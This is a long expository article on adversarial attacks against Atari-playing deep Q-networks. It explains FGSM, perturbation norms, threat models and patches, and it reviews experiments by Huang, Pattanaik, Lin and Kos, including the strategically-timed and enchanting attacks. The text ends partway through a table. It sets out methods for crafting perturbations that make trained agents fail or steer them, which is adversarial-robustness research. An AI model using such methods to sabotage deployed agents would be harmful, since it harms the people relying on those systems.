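# Adversarial attacks on Atari deep Q-networks: the work on altered observations, and how physical patches differ

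## How a deep Q-network sees a game and what an attacker can change

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to play a video game from the images on the screen and the score. An adversarial attack on a DQN is a deliberate change to those images that makes the trained network play badly, or play as the attacker wishes. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. Since 2017, researchers have tried many such attacks on DQNs that play games from the Atari 2600, an early home console. These games take little computing power to run, and the drop in score measures the damage an attack does.

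Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where they trained the same network design on seven games. It did better than all earlier approaches on six of them and better than a human expert on three. It averaged 168 points in Breakout against the expert's 31, but only 1,705 in Seaquest against the expert's 28,010. These results have long been surpassed, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020. Researchers still use the DQN as a victim, meaning the trained agent under attack, whose weights do not change during the attack.

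### Q-values and the choice of an action

At each step the agent picks one action from a short list, such as moving the joystick left or right. The seven games of 2013 offered between 4 and 18 actions. The game answers with a reward, which is the change in score, and the total reward over an episode is the return. During training the agent counts later rewards for less than immediate ones. It tries to maximise

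r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Chapman and Lechner (2020), in *Deep Q-Learning for Atari Breakout*, a tutorial with working code, set γ to 0.99. A point that arrives 69 decisions from now then counts for about half a point today.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the discounted sum that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. True Q-values obey the Bellman equation,

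Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)],

where E stands for the average over whatever chance there is in the game, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Training uses this as a consistency check. The network estimates the left side, the game supplies the reward on the right, and the training program adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. After training, one pass through the network yields a Q-value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest.

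Because the agent takes the action with the highest value, an attacker can change its move by changing which value is highest. Suppose the network's output in Breakout is 4.10 for left and 4.07 for right. The agent moves left, but an attacker who can raise the second value by 0.04 sends it right. The attacker has to overcome the gap between the top two values, however large the values themselves are.

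A flipped action may also leave the return unchanged. If the ball is still near the top of the screen, the paddle has time to come back. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that the harm may take several steps to appear, which makes an attack harder to evaluate. Lost return is therefore a better measure of an attack's success than the share of actions it changed.

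### From the television picture to 28,224 numbers

In Breakout, the emulator, the program that imitates the console, draws a colour picture 210 pixels high and 160 wide sixty times a second. Each picture consists of 100,800 numbers, three colour values per pixel. A preprocessing program converts the picture to shades of grey, which leaves 33,600 numbers, and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels, which leaves 7,056. Each pixel of the small picture covers an area about 2.5 screen pixels high and 1.9 wide, so shrinking may greatly weaken a change to a single screen pixel.

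Implementations resize the picture differently. Mnih and colleagues shrank it to 110 by 84 and then cropped a square around the playing area, because their software expected square inputs. Stable-Baselines3, a current library, resizes it straight to 84 by 84, according to its *Atari Wrappers* documentation.

The agent sees only every fourth of the sixty frames per second and repeats its last action in between. This is called frame skipping, and it means the agent makes 15 decisions per second of play. Mnih and colleagues noticed that it made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible to the agent, so they used every third frame for that game. Stable-Baselines3 also takes the maximum of each pixel over the two most recent frames, which helps with blinking objects. The blogger danieltakeshi (2016), in *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q networks on atari 2600 games*, called DeepMind's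 own account of these steps "rather ambiguous" and wrote a guide to it.

Pixel values run from 0 to 255 at this stage, and the standard wrapper in Gymnasium, a library of game environments, leaves them that way unless the user asks for scaling. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the first attack study of this kind on trained agents, rescales pixel values to between 0 and 1. On that scale, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004.

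The result is one observation, the single image that the environment sends to the agent at one step. A still picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the agent stacks its last four observations and feeds them to the network together. This stack is the network input, and it holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Many papers call it the "state", which is confusing because the emulator also has an internal state that the agent never sees.

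The stack moves along by one observation per decision:

| Decision | Oldest image | | | Newest image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 | **10** |
| 11 | 8 | 9 | **10** | 11 |
| 12 | 9 | **10** | 11 | 12 |
| 13 | **10** | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| 14 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

The network uses observation 10 in four consecutive decisions, first as the newest image and last as the oldest. With a frame skip of four, those decisions set the actions for 16 frames, a little over a quarter of a second of play.

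If an attacker alters observation 10, the change stays in the network's input through decision 13, even though a different change might work better as the game moves on. An attacker who alters the network input directly can recompute all 28,224 numbers at every decision. At decision 11, for example, this attacker can replace the version of observation 10 that the network received at decision 10. According to Wu and colleagues, Hussenot and colleagues considered this less realistic because it involves altering the agent's internal state. Two papers can therefore report the same limit on the size of a change but describe attackers of quite different strength.

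### Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

Adversarial examples first drew attention in image classification, where a network assigns a label to a photograph. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe them as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case changes, which lead the model to a wrong answer with high confidence. The change itself is the perturbation, written η, and the limit on its size is the budget, written ε. (Papers on DQNs also use ε for the share of random moves that an agent makes while it explores. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

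Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a quick way to compute such a perturbation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y the correct label, θ the network's weights, and J the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative. The attacker brightens every pixel with a positive rate by ε and darkens every pixel with a negative rate by ε. One backward pass through the network, the same kind of computation that training uses, gives all the signs.

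Suppose a linear classifier computes g(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ for a two-pixel image and outputs "seven" if g is positive and "three" if it is negative. For the image (0.5, 0.5), g is 0.5, so the output is "seven", which we assume is correct. The loss rises as g falls, so FGSM darkens the first pixel, which has a positive weight, and brightens the second, which has a negative weight. With ε = 0.15, the image becomes (0.35, 0.65), g becomes 1.05 − 1.30 = −0.25, and the output changes to "three". Darkening both pixels by 0.15 would have lowered g only to 0.35, leaving the output unchanged.

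Goodfellow and colleagues did the same with real handwriting. Their linear model for telling 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25. FGSM is exact for linear models, meaning that no other perturbation within the same per-pixel limit does more harm.

A budget of 0.25 is visible, but larger images allow much smaller budgets because the effects of changing each pixel add up. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts the output by ε · m · n. The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays the same. For a linear model with 28,224 inputs, as many as a DQN has, and ε = 0.001, the shift is about 28m, as much as switching 28 pixels with average-sized weights from black to white. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its positive and negative contributions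 to the output mostly cancel out.

This explanation is doubtful for deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the sum to apply, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test that contradicts this. The network's output bent more along the FGSM direction than along random directions, and the clean and altered images lay in different linear regions. FGSM can still work without linearity, because it only needs the signs to point the right way often enough. With ε = 0.007, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph.

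A game has no correct labels, so attackers on a DQN usually use the agent's own preferred action as y and soften the rule of choosing the highest-value action to get a usable gradient.

### Three ways to measure the size of a change

FGSM in its original form limits the change to each pixel. Other limits are possible, and the choice decides what the perturbation looks like. The usual three are norms, which are rules for turning a list of pixel changes η₁, η₂, …, η_d into a single size:

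- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel: ‖η‖∞ = max |ηᵢ|. A small limit on it permits a faint haze over the whole image.
- The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: ‖η‖₂ = √(η₁² + η₂² + … + η_d²). The attacker can put more change where it counts and less elsewhere.
- The l1 norm is the total amount of change: ‖η‖₁ = |η₁| + |η₂| + … + |η_d|. The attacker can spend everything on a handful of pixels.

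To compare the three, Huang and colleagues matched the budgets to a perturbation that changes every pixel by ε. Its l2 norm is ε√d and its l1 norm is εd, so these became the other two limits. For the l2 version the attacker moves along the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length. For the l1 version the attacker ranks the pixels by the size of their gradient and pushes the top ones as far as they will go until the budget runs out. In the two-pixel example, with ε = 0.15 and a starting value of g = 0.5, the outcomes are these:

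| Norm | Limit | Best perturbation | g afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.15 | (−0.15, +0.15) | −0.25 |
| l2 | 0.21 | (−0.18, +0.12) | −0.26 |
| l1 | 0.30 | (−0.30, 0) | −0.40 |

For a DQN's network input, √d is 168. A budget of ε = 0.001 therefore allows a change of up to 0.001 per pixel under l-infinity, a change of length 0.168 under l2, and a total change of about 28 under l1, which is enough to turn 28 black pixels white.

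Comparing the damage attacks do at the same ε favors the l1 attacker, who has the largest set of allowed perturbations to choose from. Any perturbation within the l-infinity limit is also within the matching l2 limit, and any perturbation within the l2 limit is also within the matching l1 limit.

### What defines an attacker

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. Surveys of the field usually begin by classifying attacks by the part of the agent they target. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by whether they target the state, the action, the model or the reward. Wu and colleagues find that most attacks fall in the state category, which includes the observations, and they separate attacks during training from attacks on a finished agent. For an attack on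 what a finished agent sees, the threat model must also specify what the attacker knows, where the change enters, when the attacker may make it, how large it may be, and what it is meant to achieve.

A white-box attacker knows the victim's architecture and weights and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker does not know the weights, and either queries the victim or trains a substitute network and computes perturbations on that, which may transfer, meaning that they also work on the victim. Huang and colleagues tested two black-box attackers. One knew the victim's training algorithm, settings and architecture but not the random numbers that started its training. The other did not know the algorithm or its settings either. Both had access to the game in which the victim had trained, so an attacker described as black-box can still know a good deal.

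An attacker can change the scene in front of the lens if the agent uses a camera, or else the colour screen, the processed observation, or the network input. Changes made later in this sequence allow finer control but require deeper access to the system. A screen stores whole grey levels, so a change of less than half a level, about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, disappears when software converts the image back to 8 bits per pixel. Huang and colleagues show a Pong input with a perturbation that small, which makes the agent miss the ball even though the altered image is identical to the original in 8-bit form. Nobody could carry out that attack through the screen, because it requires editing the numbers after the preprocessing program has turned them into fractions.

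An attacker may be able to act at every step or only at a few, and a few well-chosen steps may be enough. Some attackers compute one perturbation beforehand and add it to every observation, which is called a universal perturbation. An emulator pauses while the attacker computes, but a game running in real time leaves a fifteenth of a second per decision.

The size of an alteration is given by a norm and a budget, and a full description also includes how many observations the attacker alters. The attacker aims either to give the agent a low return, through any mistakes, or to cause a chosen behaviour, such as a particular action at a particular moment or a whole strategy. Causing a chosen behaviour is harder, because most wrong actions do not achieve it.

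### Patches

A patch gives up on being faint. It is a visible pattern that covers a small region and leaves the rest of the image alone:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

Here x is the original image, p is the pattern, and M is a mask of the same size as the image, with a 1 for each pixel the patch covers and a 0 elsewhere. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel, so the result is p where the patch covers the image and x everywhere else. If a black patch covers the first pixel of the two-pixel image, the image becomes (0, 0.5) and g falls to −1. The result would be the same whatever the first pixel's original value.

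That independence distinguishes a patch from noise confined to a region. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) adds noise N to the pixels under a mask M, giving x + N · M, so the result still depends on the original image. A patch can move a pixel through its whole range from 0 to 1, so a small l-infinity budget can't describe it, and the natural measure is the area it covers.

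The formula follows *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), in which a patch covered 42 by 42 pixels of a 299 by 299 photograph, about 2% of its area, away from the main object. The same share of a DQN's observation would be a square of 12 by 12 pixels. A patch computed for one photograph and one position failed when shifted by a single pixel. Patches trained over random photographs and positions were much more robust. On new photographs, those with ordinary pixel values changed the classifier's original answer 78.9% of the time. Patches whose values could go beyond the range from 0 to 1 changed it every time, but no screen or printer can show such values.

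All of these were digital patches, which software writes into the image data. A physical patch is a printed or displayed pattern in the scene itself. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues optimised a pattern for its average effect over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, then printed it as a sticker. A classifier labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid the sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

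Brown and colleagues thought the sticker worked because a classifier must name one thing in the picture and the patch was more conspicuous to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues examined the gradients for their own patches and found that they often attributed little of the misclassification to the patched area, which is evidence against that explanation. A DQN repeatedly ranks actions as the picture changes instead of naming one object, so success against a classifier is only weak evidence that a patch will work against an agent. A physical patch must also reach the agent through its camera, at whatever distance, angle and lighting the scene provides.

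## Experiments that alter every frame with full access to the network

The first experiments on trained Atari agents gave the attacker far more freedom than a physical patch allows. Huang and colleagues let the attacker read the victim's weights, compute a new perturbation at every decision and add it directly to the network input. They wanted to know how much a small perturbation would reduce the agent's return, and whether the reduction depends on the game, the training algorithm or the norm used to limit the perturbation. They chose FGSM because it is fast to compute, and accepted that a slower method might succeed more often.

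### How to get a gradient from a DQN

FGSM needs a loss that changes slightly when the image changes slightly. A DQN that picks the action with the highest value does not provide one. Suppose a Breakout agent's Q-values are 4.10 for left, 4.07 for right and 3.50 for staying put. Its choice, written as probabilities, is 1 for left and 0 for the other two actions. The attacker's loss is minus the logarithm of the preferred action's probability, which is −log 1 = 0. If one pixel gets slightly brighter and the top two values move to 4.099 and 4.071, the agent still goes left and the loss is still 0, so the gradient is zero. The loss changes only where two actions tie, and it jumps there, so the gradient is undefined at those inputs.

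Huang and colleagues replaced the hard choice with a softmax, which turns any list of values into probabilities that vary smoothly:

π(a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

In the example, the softmax gives left 39.7%, right 38.5% and staying put 21.8%. The loss is now −log 0.397 = 0.92, and even a tiny change to any of the three Q-values changes it. Only the attacker uses the softmax. The agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

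Writing out the gradient shows where this loss leads the attacker. With a* for the preferred action,

∇J = Σ π(b) · (∇Q(s, b) − ∇Q(s, a*)), where the sum runs over the other actions b.

The attacker raises the other actions relative to the preferred one, giving more weight to those that are already more probable. In this example, moving right gets 64% of the weight and staying put gets 36%. With only two actions, the sum would have a single term, and the attacker would close the gap between those actions.

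With d for the number of inputs and g for the gradient ∇J, the l-infinity perturbation is ε · sign(g) and the l2 perturbation is ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂. The l1 attacker pushes the inputs with the largest |gᵢ| to 0 or 1, up to a total change of εd. None of the three perturbations depends on the length of g, so a very small gradient works as well as a large one, unless it is exactly zero. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) shows an FGSM perturbation for a DQN in Pong. Its grey patches mark pixels that stay unchanged because the sign of their gradient is zero. Hidden units in these networks output zero whenever their weighted input is negative, so the patches are probably regions that feed only units that are outputting zero at that moment.

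Applying a softmax to the Q-values became standard. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, also does this when it defines FGSM.

### Four games and three training algorithms

Huang and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms on each of four games, Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The algorithms were DQN, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). TRPO and A3C both train a network to output action probabilities, from which the agent draws its move. TRPO limits how far one update may shift those probabilities, while A3C runs many learners in parallel. All the agents had the same small network, so differences between algorithms can't come from the architecture. The network was taken from the DQN work of 2013 and has two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a layer of 256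 units.

For each pair of game and algorithm, the experimenters trained five networks from different random starts and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best. Seaquest with A3C yielded only one. The study therefore attacked at most 36 networks, of which at most 12 were DQNs. Each reported return is an average over ten episodes, which reduces the effect of luck within a network's games but gives little information about how much trained networks differ from one another.

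Keeping only agents that play well also matters for the attack, because the loss is computed as if the agent's preferred action were correct. Pushing a poor agent away from its preferred action might even improve its play.

Returns fell substantially in every game and for every algorithm. In many cases an l-infinity budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. DQNs were the most susceptible, especially to l-infinity perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

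Part of that difference may come from how the agents choose actions. If a perturbation lowers the probability of the best move from 90% to 40%, a TRPO agent still makes that move 40% of the time, whereas a DQN stops making it as soon as another action has a higher value. The TRPO and A3C agents also each trained for 200 million steps, while the DQN agents trained for two days on different hardware, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

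A recent test did not reproduce the gap. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran FGSM as a baseline against four kinds of agent in Breakout, with a limit on the l2 norm and ten runs each. The fourth kind, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is a successor to TRPO. The percentages are the share of the undisturbed return that each agent kept under attack.

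| Agent | No attack | FGSM, weights known | FGSM through a substitute network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 (10%) | 118 (33%) |
| A3C | 385 | 35 (9%) | 120 (31%) |
| TRPO | 416 | 35 (8%) | 128 (31%) |
| PPO | 427 | 41 (10%) | 130 (31%) |

When the attacker knew the weights, every agent lost about 90% of its return, and an attack that strong could hide differences in susceptibility. The attack through a substitute did much less damage, so a difference would have been easier to see, but the DQN was no more susceptible than the other agents there either. Results from one game do not overturn a result from four, but they are a reason not to consider it settled that DQNs are especially fragile.

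### What a budget of 0.001 allows

Converted to 8-bit grey levels, the three limits at ε = 0.001 look very different:

| Norm | Limit | In 8-bit grey levels | After rounding to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.001 × 255 = 0.255 of a level per number | About a quarter of a level everywhere | Nothing is left |
| l2 | 0.001 × √28,224 = 0.168 | 43 levels if it all goes into one number | Only the larger changes are left |
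| l1 | 0.001 × 28,224 = 28.2 | 28 numbers from black to white | Practically everything is left |

The l-infinity attacker moves a pixel at grey level 100 to 100.255 or 99.745, and both round back to 100. Software that cuts off the fraction instead of rounding would turn 99.745 into 99, so darkened pixels would stay darker. A normal screen also shows only whole grey levels, so it could not have displayed the attack that often halved returns in 2017.

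In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a test of whether the damage depended on changes too fine for any image file to hold. They attacked a later variant of the DQN with the 2017 objective, lowering the probability of the preferred action, at ε = 1/255, which is one full grey level and about four times the earlier budget. Over 50 episodes per game, the average return fell from 21 to −21 in Pong, which means the agent lost every point. It fell from 33.9 to 0 in Freeway, from 1,317 to 0 in BankHeist and from 41,492 to 0 in RoadRunner.

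A perturbation large enough to survive 8-bit storage can eliminate an agent's entire return. Li and colleagues changed the agent's input, however, rather than a picture on a screen. An attacker who changed the picture would face other obstacles. For instance, a black pixel cannot get darker, and shrinking the picture blends neighbouring pixels.

### The fake ball

Huang and colleagues found that, at equal ε, the l1 perturbations did the most damage of the three. The l1 attacker also has the widest choice of perturbations, so this ranking does not show that a few large changes are inherently better than many small ones. The attacker can still do this damage while leaving most of the image unchanged, because 28 numbers are only 0.1% of the input. The attacker can change more numbers if the pixels start out grey, because moving a pixel from 0.5 to black or white uses only half as much of the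 l1 budget as moving it from black to white.

In the best-known example, a Pong agent picks a good move on the unaltered input as the ball approaches. The optimal l1 perturbation adds a second, "fake" ball below the real one, and the agent misses the real ball and loses the point. The attack used no description of a ball. It produced the shape by ranking pixels by their gradients, which suggests that the Q-values depended heavily on a few pixels around the ball's expected position.

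A person who saw two balls on the screen might also go for the wrong one, but an agent that misses the ball because of an invisible haze has reacted to something no human would see.

### Perturbations computed on another network

For their two black-box attackers, Huang and colleagues computed the perturbations on another network trained on the same game, either with the victim's algorithm or with a different one. They tried every combination of attacking and target network. With up to three networks per algorithm for each game, each victim algorithm had at most six combinations with attackers trained by the same algorithm and 18 with attackers trained by the others. Seaquest had only one A3C network, so they couldn't test the same-algorithm attack there.

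Attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less about the victim network. Perturbations computed on the victim itself lowered returns the most, followed by those computed on another network trained with the same algorithm, and then those computed on a network trained with a different algorithm. Even this last group cut returns significantly in most games, particularly at larger ε. The Breakout results from He and colleagues are consistent with these findings.

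The l1 perturbations were an exception. For most games and algorithms, they worked nearly as well across algorithms as with the victim's own weights. A likely explanation is that any network that plays Pong well has to follow the ball, so the fake ball should mislead all of them, whereas the effect of many tiny changes depends more on the particular weights.

All the networks in these tests had the same layers and received the same preprocessed images, which helped the attacker. Even the attacker who supposedly knew nothing about the victim's training worked with an identical architecture. Later black-box experiments removed some of these advantages.

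### Away from the best action or towards the worst

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues criticized the earlier attack because lowering the probability of the best action does not necessarily raise the probability of the worst one. This matters because an agent that takes its second-best action may lose almost nothing, whereas any wrong label is a failure for an image classifier.

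The three Breakout values from above illustrate the point. Suppose the attacker can afford one of two perturbations, one that raises the value of right by 0.60 or one that raises the value of staying put by 0.65:

| | Left | Right | Stay | Agent's move | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.10 | 4.07 | 3.50 | Left | 0 |
| Raise right | 4.10 | 4.67 | 3.50 | Right | 0.03 |
| Raise stay | 4.10 | 4.07 | 4.15 | Stay | 0.60 |

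The unaltered Q-values determine how much value the agent loses, because the game has not changed. Raising the Q-value of right lowers the softmax probability of left to 30%, while raising the Q-value of stay lowers it only to 33%. An attacker who minimises the probability of left will therefore raise right, and the agent will make a move that is almost as good as left. An attacker who maximises the probability of stay will instead raise stay, which brings that probability to 35% rather than 17% and makes the agent lose twenty times as much value.

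Pattanaik and colleagues accordingly proposed to minimise

J = −log π(a_w),

where a_w is the action with the lowest Q-value. They present a theorem that this gives the optimal attack. The proof is short, because they define an attack as a perturbation that makes the worst action more probable, and minimising J does exactly that. The result also needs Q-values that are close to correct, an assumption they state. And a Q-value presupposes good play from the next step on, so the theorem covers one decision at a time, unlike later work on attackers that plan for the whole episode.

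The full procedure from Pattanaik and colleagues adds a check that the earlier attack lacked. The attacker computes the gradient of J, scales it to length 1 and tries several random distances along it. For each altered observation, the attacker works out which action the agent would take and looks up the value of that action in the true situation, then keeps the altered observation that leads to the lowest value. Pattanaik and colleagues also tested a naive version that uses random noise instead of the gradient but includes the same check. A third version followed the gradient for an equal number of steps and kept the endpoint without checking it.

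They compared these attacks on two small control problems, not on Atari games. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. In mountain car, it rocks an underpowered car out of a valley. The attacked agents were double DQNs, a variant that corrects the DQN's tendency to overestimate values, and an older kind of Q-learning built on smooth bump-shaped functions. The gradient attack with the check did the most damage, followed by the random noise with the check. The unchecked gradient descent and the attack from 2017 did less. The older Q-learning agents held up better than the networks.

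The ranking is better evidence for the check than for the new loss, because random noise with the check beat gradient descent without it. Cart-pole also has only two actions, so lowering the probability of the better one is the same as raising the probability of the worse one. Both losses therefore give the same gradient direction, and the advantage in cart-pole has to come from something else, such as the search over distances. The success of random noise probably does not carry over to Atari either. A handful of random samples covers the possibilities fairly well when an observation has four numbers, as in cart-pole, or two, as in mountain car, but covers almost none of them when it has 28,224, as in Atari.

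*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) supplies the missing Atari comparison, though its victim is A2C, a close relative of A3C, and not a DQN. One attack uses a learned value function, called a critic, to find perturbations that lead to low-value actions, much as Pattanaik and colleagues did. Another, in two variants, moves the agent's choice as far as possible from its usual one without regard to how bad the new action is. The table gives average returns, with a single FGSM step for each attack:

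| | Qbert | Pong | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| No attack | 13,564 | 21 | 634 | 15,222 |
| Random noise | 14,394 | 21 | 459 | 14,939 |
| Towards low-value actions | 168 | −21 | 150 | 208 |
| Away from the usual action | 193 or 156 | −21 | 109 or 183 | 280 or 529 |

Random noise had no clear effect in three of the games, so the damage comes from the direction of the perturbation. Targeting low-value actions beat both variants of the other attack only in Beam Rider. Pattanaik and colleagues' objection is right in principle, but when an attacker interferes at every step of an Atari game, almost any sustained series of wrong actions seems to be enough to cause the damage.

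Targeting the worst action also makes the attacker depend on good value estimates. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) makes this point about critic-based attacks on agents with continuous controls, where a poorly learned value function gives the attacker no correct direction to follow. The same problem could affect attacks on a DQN, which mostly takes actions with high estimated values during training and so has less data for estimating the values of bad ones.

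A stronger optimiser does not reliably help the attacker. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps where FGSM takes one, so it can usually push the loss higher. In the A2C tests, however, agents mostly kept as much return under ten PGD steps as under a single FGSM step, or more. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark, reports the same for a DQN in LunarLander, a landing game whose observation has eight numbers. The DQN's normalised score fell to 0.793 under FGSM but only to 0.848 under PGD. For SAC, an algorithm with continuous actions, PGD reduced the score to 0.590. PGD probably did no better against the DQN because the loss is only a proxy for the return, and raising it further gains the attacker nothing once the top action has changed.

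### Rewriting the past at every decision

The attacker in the 2017 experiments recomputed the perturbation for the whole stack of observations at each decision, so a fake ball could appear in observation 10 at decision 10 and be gone from it at decision 11. A change to a screen or a scene cannot do this, because it cannot alter observations the agent has already received.

An attacker who can alter only the newest observation can change 7,056 numbers at each decision. At ε = 0.001, the l2 limit falls from 0.168 to 0.084 and the l1 limit from 28.2 to about 7. After four decisions, all the images in the stack are perturbed, but three of the perturbations were computed for earlier decisions. The returns that Huang and colleagues measured do not show how much of the damage such an attacker could still do.

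The experiments also don't show how many of the perturbations mattered. At 15 decisions per second, an agent makes 900 decisions in a minute of play. It might lose half its return through hundreds of slightly bad moves, or through a few bad moves when the ball was about to pass the paddle. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), which appeared three months later, describes the earlier attack as one that alters every frame. Its own experiments on an A3C agent in Pong include attacks that leave most frames unaltered.

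## Experiments that alter fewer frames or fewer pixels

An attacker who alters every frame of Pong probably wastes most of the effort, because most wrong moves don't lose a point. Researchers therefore measured how few frames an attacker needs to alter, and later how few pixels in each frame.

### Attacking when the agent strongly prefers one action

An episode of L steps offers 2ᴸ ways to choose which steps to attack. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, stated the attacker's problem as

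minimise R(s₁ + b₁δ₁, …, s_L + b_Lδ_L), subject to b₁ + … + b_L ≤ Γ,

where R is the expected return, sₜ the network input at step t and δₜ the perturbation. Each bₜ is 1 if the attacker acts at step t and 0 otherwise, and Γ is the largest number of steps the attacker may alter. An exact solution is out of reach, because every changed action leads to different inputs later on and the problem grows exponentially with L. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), which concerns attacks on driving agents, starts from almost the same problem and describes it as particularly challenging.

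Lin and colleagues settled for a rule of thumb. They measured how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst:

c(s) = max π(a) − min π(a)

The attacker acts whenever this preference gap c(s) reaches a threshold β. An A3C agent outputs the probabilities π(a) directly. For a DQN, the attacker divides each Q-value by a temperature T, which sets how sharply the probabilities differ, and then applies the same softmax as in the attack on every frame. Lin and colleagues used T = 1, which leaves the Q-values unchanged.

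Here are two invented frames from Pong:

| | Q(up) | Q(stay) | Q(down) | Probabilities | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on the far side | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 34%, 33%, 32% | 0.02 |
| Ball near the paddle | 1.50 | 0.40 | −0.70 | 69%, 23%, 8% | 0.62 |

With β = 0.5, the attacker alters only the second frame. If these Q-values were ten times as large, the gaps would be 0.16 and almost 1, so the attacker has to choose β separately for each agent. The threshold also does not fix the number of attacked steps, which depends on how often the agent has a strong preference.

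A more direct measure for a DQN is the difference between the Q-values themselves, which estimates how much return the agent loses by making the worst move once and playing well afterwards. This difference is 0.05 in the first frame and 2.20 in the second. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related measure in an attack on teams of agents. The attacker favours the steps at which a planning model predicts the largest drop in Q-values over the attack.

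To alter a chosen frame, Lin and colleagues used a method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that searches for a small perturbation leading to a specified output. They specified the agent's least preferred action. They let each pixel change by at most 0.007, or nearly two grey levels.

"Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" tested DQN and A3C agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command, varying the threshold β, which controls how often the attack occurs, and recording the return at each rate of attack. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them. This figure comes from the finished curves, however, and a real attacker would have to choose β beforehand. The curves also include no attack on randomly chosen steps, so they do not show how much the timing mattered, and attacking any quarter of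 the steps might have been enough.

### Steering the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also tried to steer the agent into a particular situation, using what they called the enchanting attack. They first trained a network to predict future game images from the current image and a list of actions. At each step, the attacker generates 2,000 random action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and keeps the 400 whose final image is closest to the target. The attacker then draws new sequences that resemble those 400 and repeats the selection. After the last round, the attacker perturbs the agent's input so that the agent chooses the first action of the best sequence. After the agent acts, the attacker makes a new plan, in case the agent did not do as intended.

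To choose targets, Lin and colleagues saved the game at ten points in an episode, took H random actions from each and recorded the resulting image. Then they restored the saved game and tried to steer the agent to that image. When H was below 40, or less than three seconds of play at 15 decisions per second, they succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. The attack was less effective in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

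This is evidence of short-term control over the agent, but weaker evidence that an attacker could lead it into disaster. A few random actions usually lead to an ordinary situation nearby. The published success rates cover only attacked agents, and some of those agents may have come close to the target even without the attack. Distance between images is also a crude criterion, because a misplaced ball changes only a few pixels.

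### Regular intervals and the value function

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song compared FGSM with random noise, a comparison missing from the experiments on the preference gap. They attacked an A3C agent that played Pong from images of 42 by 42 pixels. They first added random noise, which brightened each pixel by an amount between 0 and a fixed maximum. A maximum of 0.02 had little effect, while 0.05 severely reduced the return. FGSM was harmful with much smaller perturbations, and all their timing experiments used ε = 0.001.

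They tried three ways of interfering less often:

| What the attacker does | Effect on the return |
|---|---|
| Alters every tenth frame and leaves the others clean | Weak |
| Computes a perturbation every tenth frame and reuses it on the frames in between | As strong as a new perturbation for every frame |
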